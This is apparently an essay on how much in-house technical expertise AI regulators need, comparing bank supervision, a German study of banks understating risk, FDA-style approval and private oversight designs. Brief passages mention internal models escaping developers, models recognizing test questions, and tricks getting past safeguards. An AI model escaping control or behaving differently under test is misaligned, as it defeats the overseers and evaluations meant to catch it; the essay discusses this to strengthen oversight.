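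Christoph reports that the Digital Services Act team had a larger staff than the AI Office and years of experience with EU competition cases. Its evidence was also easier to get, because anyone can look at a platform's design or find illegal products on it, while the evidence about an escaped model is mostly in the developer's logs. The AI Office will have done well if it keeps up the same pace with fewer people and harder cases.

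Starting a case early doesn't mean it will end soon. The Commission fined the shopping platform Temu €200 million on May 28, 2026, according to Eunews (2026), 33 months after the Digital Services Act began to apply to the first large platforms (Temu came under it later). Christoph thinks the early proceedings changed how platforms behaved anyway, because companies saw that the Commission was willing to act. The same might happen with AI developers. A case that takes two or three years would end long after the company had replaced the model, so any practical benefit would have to come from changes the company made during the case.

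Over four months, the Office sent letters with questions to dozens of companies and got replies from the two that matter most in this case. It did this with about 70 people in the two units most involved. The record does not yet show whether those people can tell a complete technical answer from an incomplete one. That is harder than getting replies, and Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors misjudged the main risk even though they received plenty of documents.

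If the Office paused after receiving the replies, the reason would also be hard to determine. It might lack the staff to analyze them, its lawyers might doubt that the Act covers testing, or the companies might have fixed the problems privately. The Office's next requests would help distinguish these explanations. Detailed follow-up questions about particular logs would suggest that engineers had studied the answers. A demand for access under Article 92 would test whether the Office can check a company's account independently.

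## Whether the expertise must sit inside the regulator

The EU AI Office used outside scientists to help write its October questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. It could also have contractors run its tests and private firms do most of the routine oversight, so that it would need to hire fewer scarce specialists. But if its own staff cannot tell good outside work from bad, the office will depend on those contractors and firms as it now depends on developers.

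### The argument for in-house experts

Judging a developer's evidence takes much the same skills as producing it. Someone who has never built a test for a frontier model may not notice that the questions were too easy, that the model recognized them, or that the refusals came from a filter rather than the model. Mehta (2026) therefore argues in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that regulators should employ machine-learning specialists who can verify companies' claims independently.

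People often judge work they could not do themselves. Judges, for example, decide patent cases about chemistry with the help of expert witnesses. But a judge hears experts from both sides, while a regulator may hear only the company's, so somebody on the regulator's side has to know enough to dispute the company's claims. That person does not need to be able to train a frontier model, because checking a result mostly takes skill in test design and statistics, and people with those skills are easier to hire. This justifies having some specialists in the regulator, but far fewer than a developer has.

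Outside experts also bring conflicts of interest. Many people who understand frontier models work for a developer, own shares in one or hope for a contract. An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays may lose the client by being strict. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, wants private bodies to do most of the oversight, but concedes that some of their staff would probably come from the industry and might have a financial stake in it.

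Officials have conflicts of interest too, since they may want a job at a developer or come to share its views. An outside evaluator hired by the regulator could be more independent than an official about to leave for OpenAI, so who chooses and pays the expert matters more than who employs them. But that evaluator may still want developers' business next year. A regulator can impose a cooling-off period on its own staff, while a small firm cannot easily promise to refuse such work.

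The third argument, made by Michael Bennett in an essay on the forum LessWrong, is that regulators need people who study individual companies continuously, because periodic inspections and standard reports cannot keep up with complex, fast-moving industries. Such people can notice when a company's explanation contradicts one it gave a year earlier.

One objection from the history of bank supervision is that permanent posts do not guarantee long experience. The heads of the New York Fed's bank teams stayed for only 2.3 years on average. Staff whom other districts lent to Dallas in 1986 also helped stop the growth in risk-taking without knowing the local savings and loans. But they already knew the business and its rules, and they arrived more than two years after most of the local supervisors had resigned. A contractor could also learn a company well over several years, but would take that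 knowledge away when the contract ended unless the regulator kept the files and someone who could understand them.

### German banks that measured their own risk

A regulator could save a lot of work by accepting companies' own measurements. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) expect the public to keep relying on large AI developers for information about risk, even if independent testing expands. German banking is a test case for what happens when a company's measurements also determine how strictly it is regulated.

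Until 2007, a German bank generally needed about €8 of capital for every €100 it lent unsecured to a company. An international agreement called Basel II then let banks use their own models to estimate each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year. A lower estimate reduced the capital the bank needed. Supervisors had to approve each model first, and the bank had to show it had used the model internally for at least three years.

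*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) covers 1,603 German banks. Only 45, mostly large ones, adopted the new model-based approach, but they accounted for about half the loans. Supervisors approved the models one group of loans at a time, over several years. In the meantime, each of these banks reported estimates for all its loans, but only some of the estimates affected how much capital it needed.

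Behn and colleagues therefore compared estimates for companies that borrowed from two of these banks in the same year, where the estimate affected capital at only one of them. A company that defaults on one loan normally counts as defaulting on all of them, so both banks were estimating the same likelihood of default. The estimates that affected capital were 22% to 29% lower, which reduced the required capital for a typical loan by 12.5% to 17.5%.

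| Loans from the 45 banks, 2008–2012 | Estimate affected capital | Estimate did not affect capital |
|---|---|---|
| Average reported chance of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, by year | 2.1% to 3.0% | 1.9% to 2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

Banks charged higher interest on the loans they reported as safer, which suggests that they knew the real risk. The error was largest where a low estimate saved the most capital. In the group of loans with the lowest estimates, banks reported an average default risk of 0.06%, but 0.53% defaulted. Behn and colleagues calculate that using actual default rates instead of reported ones would have raised the capital required for the unsecured part of these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

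Most of the error came from new lending. Banks' estimates for loans made in the year after the reform understated 2009 defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more than their estimates for loans made the year before it. Banks do not seem to have lowered their estimates for old loans once supervisors approved a model, a change supervisors could easily have noticed. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks may have left out unfavorable impressions that are hard to verify, such as doubts about a borrower's managers. If so, the information going into the approved models got worse while the models themselves stayed the same.

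Other explanations are possible, for example that supervisors were too close to the banks, or that they expected some understatement and tolerated it. The study covers a financial crisis, when any model might have been too optimistic, but the gap persisted through the recovery. It was also wider at banks with little capital to spare, which is hard to explain as honest error.

The study gives reason not to rely on companies' figures, but it also shows that in-house experts are not enough. Trained supervisors had examined and approved these models. Researchers found the error by comparing the estimates with actual defaults and with other banks' estimates, using data the German central bank already held.

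An AI regulator would find such a check harder. Banks record every default, but nobody records most of a chatbot's harmful answers, so the regulator would have to test the model. Suppose a developer reports that its chatbot answers 0.75% of medical questions dangerously, and the true rate is 1%. The reported rate understates the risk by a quarter, about as much as the German banks did. In 1,000 test questions, the regulator would see about 10 dangerous answers instead of the 7 or 8 expected from the reported rate, and chance could easily explain the difference. In 10,000 questions, it would see about 100 instead of 75, which would rarely happen by chance.

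Bank regulators have since limited how much a bank can gain from a model that understates its risk. Mehta notes that under the latest Basel rules, a bank's own models cannot reduce its total risk figure below 72.5% of what a standard formula gives. This limit works even if supervisors miss the flaw in a particular model. AI regulators have no accepted standard formula for a similar limit, so for now they depend more on people who can check the numbers.

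### Five designs for oversight

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills proposes a system like bank supervision. The law would prohibit certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer accepted supervision. At first, officials would mainly spread good safety practices from one developer to another. If serious risks appeared, officials could delay a release, require changes or revoke a license. Wills argues that this suits a field where nobody yet knows enough to write detailed rules. But the full article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, recommends supervision only where no other approach can work and the goal is important enough to justify giving officials so much discretion.

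Others start from the FDA's power to keep a drug off the market. Carpenter (2024), in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, explains that a company must test its product before sale, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether to allow it. A company with more products on the way has a strong reason to stay on good terms with the regulator. AI Now Institute's *Why an Independent Agency?* favors approval before release because it makes companies responsible for checking their systems for harm. The institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) adds that the FDA helped create a field of expertise on drugs, outside the agency as well as inside it.

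Carpenter, a co-author of the study on FDA deadlines, doubts that the approach fits frontier AI well. A drug is one identifiable molecule, and after a century of research doctors know most of the ways a drug can cause harm. Developers can adapt one AI model into many others, and nobody can list everything that might go wrong. If the law required approval for every adapted version, reviewers would have too many to examine properly. If it covered only a few models, dangerous ones could escape review. AI Now does not want to copy the FDA in full either, according to AI Now Institute's *What Can We Learn from the FDA Model for AI Regulation?*

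Ball would leave most of the oversight to private bodies. A government commission would license several of them, and each would set its own standards and audit the developers that joined it once a year. Joining would be voluntary, but developers that joined would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by people who misused their models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. They would still be liable if one of their internal models escaped and did damage, as in the break-ins of July 2026.

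Developers might choose the most lenient overseer. To counter this, Ball would let the commission revoke a negligent overseer's license, which would end the legal protection of every developer it had certified. Ball calls this a "blunt instrument" and wants the commission to use it only for serious misconduct. Like the early bank supervisors who could do little except close a bank, a commission might hesitate to revoke a license, because doing so would punish careful developers for another developer's failures.

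Ball and Ramakrishnan address a different question, whom the rules should cover, and propose companies that spend, for example, more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Laws that cover only models trained with more than a set amount of computation can miss important ones. OpenAI's o1-mini almost certainly fell below the usual threshold, yet it beat many frontier models at coding. Rules for companies can also address dangers that do not come from any one model, such as a disloyal employee or a stolen training method. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not say how strict the rules should be, so their proposal could work with any of the other designs.

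Mehta is concerned with risks that build up across several companies. Under Mehta's proposal, developers and outside researchers would report dangerous abilities and security failures to a government clearinghouse, which would pass the reports to specialist groups that could respond. If the same trick got past the safeguards of two developers' models, the clearinghouse could notice it before either company did. The proposal covers only models that companies use internally, though Mehta suggests extending it to released models later.

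Mehta would also require stronger safeguards for models that had undergone less testing. One measure counts the hours that experts spend trying to make a model misbehave, and gives less weight to testers with limited independence or access:

$$\text{weighted hours}=\sum_i h_i\,\iota_i\,\alpha_i.$$

Here $h_i$ is the number of hours tester $i$ worked, $\iota_i$ is a score for independence between 0 and 1, and $\alpha_i$ depends on access. $\alpha_i$ is 1 for a tester with the model's weights and 0.2 for one who can only ask ordinary questions, so 100 hours of questions from a fully independent tester count as 20. Mehta calls the values of $\alpha_i$ placeholders and acknowledges that measures like this could create false confidence.

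Each design depends on a different kind of in-house skill:

| Design | In-house staff it assumes | What could go wrong without them |
|---|---|---|
| Bank-style supervision | An expert team for each developer | Officials accept the developer's account of itself |
| Approval before release | Enough reviewers for every model that needs approval | Long delays, or approvals that mean little |
| Licensed private overseers | A small group that can judge the overseers' technical work | Lax overseers keep their licenses |
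| Rules for companies | Accountants to decide who is covered; experts to match whatever duties the law adds | The right companies file reports that nobody understands |
| System-wide early warning | Machine-learning staff to check figures, and specialists in each threat | Companies adjust their figures, and warnings lead to no action |

### Help from outside

The EU's most formal source of outside advice is the 60-member Scientific Panel. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, the panel can send the AI Office a *qualified alert* if it suspects that a model poses a specific risk at EU level or belongs in the "systemic risk" category. The alert must set out the facts and reasons, and it is enough for the Office to start evaluating the model.

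The panel cannot demand information from a company itself, but it can ask the Commission to do so. It also cannot force the Office to act. Its main advantage is that it can put a warning on record when officials are reluctant to raise one. The FDA scientist who wanted to restrict Vioxx had no comparable way to bypass his managers.

The panel adds little working time. If each member gave it 20 days a year (an invented figure), the total would be 1,200 days, equivalent to five or six full-time staff. That would help with reviewing a difficult case but not with watching dozens of providers.

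The Commission can also appoint outside experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. This makes most sense for rare skills that the Office needs only occasionally, such as judging whether an answer would help someone make a dangerous virus. It makes less sense for routine monitoring, because a contractor would have to see confidential files from several competitors and might later work for one of them. Contractors may also be hard to find, as the EU's Code of Practice anticipates.

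Independent audits are the least expensive option for the regulator, but also the one it controls least. The six companies that promised the White House external audits will each hire their own auditor. A regulator could rely on these audits much as Fed examiners now rely on a bank's internal auditors, but someone at the regulator would need to know enough about auditing to judge whether the audits were sound.

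### The case against powerful supervisors

Critics object to the power that expert supervisors would have. Wills acknowledges that discretion can lead to arbitrary or biased decisions. A written rule tells every company in advance what it must do, but a supervisor who can object to anything that seems unsafe may treat two companies differently for the same conduct, and neither can be sure how to comply. A cautious company might drop a useful product to avoid a dispute. Supervisors also have a reason to be too strict, because the public will blame them for a disaster they allowed but will rarely notice the benefits of a product they delayed.

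Ball argues that a central AI regulator would also attract pressure from outside the AI industry. AI threatens the incomes of lawyers, teachers, media companies and health care providers, among others. If one agency could slow frontier models, all these groups would lobby it. They might, for example, ask it to require licensed professionals to review any AI output that competes with their profession's work. Ball thinks elected legislators should settle such conflicts openly.

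Ball also expects a government agency to be slow to adopt the AI tools it would need, and to be short of money even if both parties supported it. The US bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips has bipartisan support but, Ball says, too little funding and outdated computer systems. Companies might also share sensitive information more readily with a neutral private body than with an agency that could use it against them. R Street Institute's *We absolutely do not need an FDA for AI* quotes Adam Thierer, who points out that America had no "Federal Internet Agency" during the digital revolution and argues that it does not need a department for AI now.

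Mehta also warns that a government could use safety reports to monitor what companies' models can do, force companies to help its intelligence services, or punish those it dislikes. The US government's treatment of Anthropic's models and of the federal testing center's leaders in 2026 makes this easy to imagine.

These are good reasons to limit a regulator's power but weaker reasons to limit its expertise. An agency with few experts may block products it should approve, or take longer to approve them. The FDA reviewed new drugs much faster after it hired more reviewers, and the banks that Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser studied did not grow more slowly under closer supervision. Neither case proves that the same would hold for AI, particularly since AI products change much faster than drugs or loans.

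Private oversight would not remove the political pressure either, because interest groups could lobby the commission that licenses the overseers. They would have less to gain, since Ball would not give the commission broad power to write rules. Mehta's safeguards for a public regulator include strict limits on how it uses companies' data, court review, and laws that expire unless the legislature renews them. Expiry dates could also help interest groups that had captured the regulator, because they would only have to block the renewal.

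### Work the regulator cannot delegate

A regulator has to choose its own questions, because a contractor will usually look only for the harms it was hired to find. Somebody has to notice when an incident report does not fit any existing test, and ask for a new test. The regulator is best placed to do this because it is often the only body that can see confidential reports from several companies.

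It also has to check the people it relies on. Suppose contractors ran all 120 tests in the middle staffing estimate and the regulator's staff repeated 12 of them. The regulator would then need five or six people for this work instead of 55. If 10 of the contractors' 120 tests were badly wrong, the chance that a random choice of 12 would include at least one of them is

$$1-\frac{108}{120}\times\frac{107}{119}\times\cdots\times\frac{99}{111}\approx 0.67.$$

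If only one test was wrong, the chance of finding it would be 10%. The staff should therefore choose some tests to repeat at random and the rest where a mistake would do most harm. Repeating tests also keeps their skills up to date, whereas people who only read reports may gradually lose the ability to judge them.

Finally, officials have to decide what to do. Before ordering a company to withdraw a model, they must weigh the possible harm against the loss to its users, often with incomplete evidence. Outside experts can estimate the harm, but they have no public authority to make the decision and do not have to defend it in court. Officials need their own advisers who can explain the evidence within hours, because a company can replace a model faster than a regulator can hire a contractor. At least one of those advisers should be responsible for checking whether everyone is focused on the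 wrong problem, which is what happened at Silicon Valley Bank.
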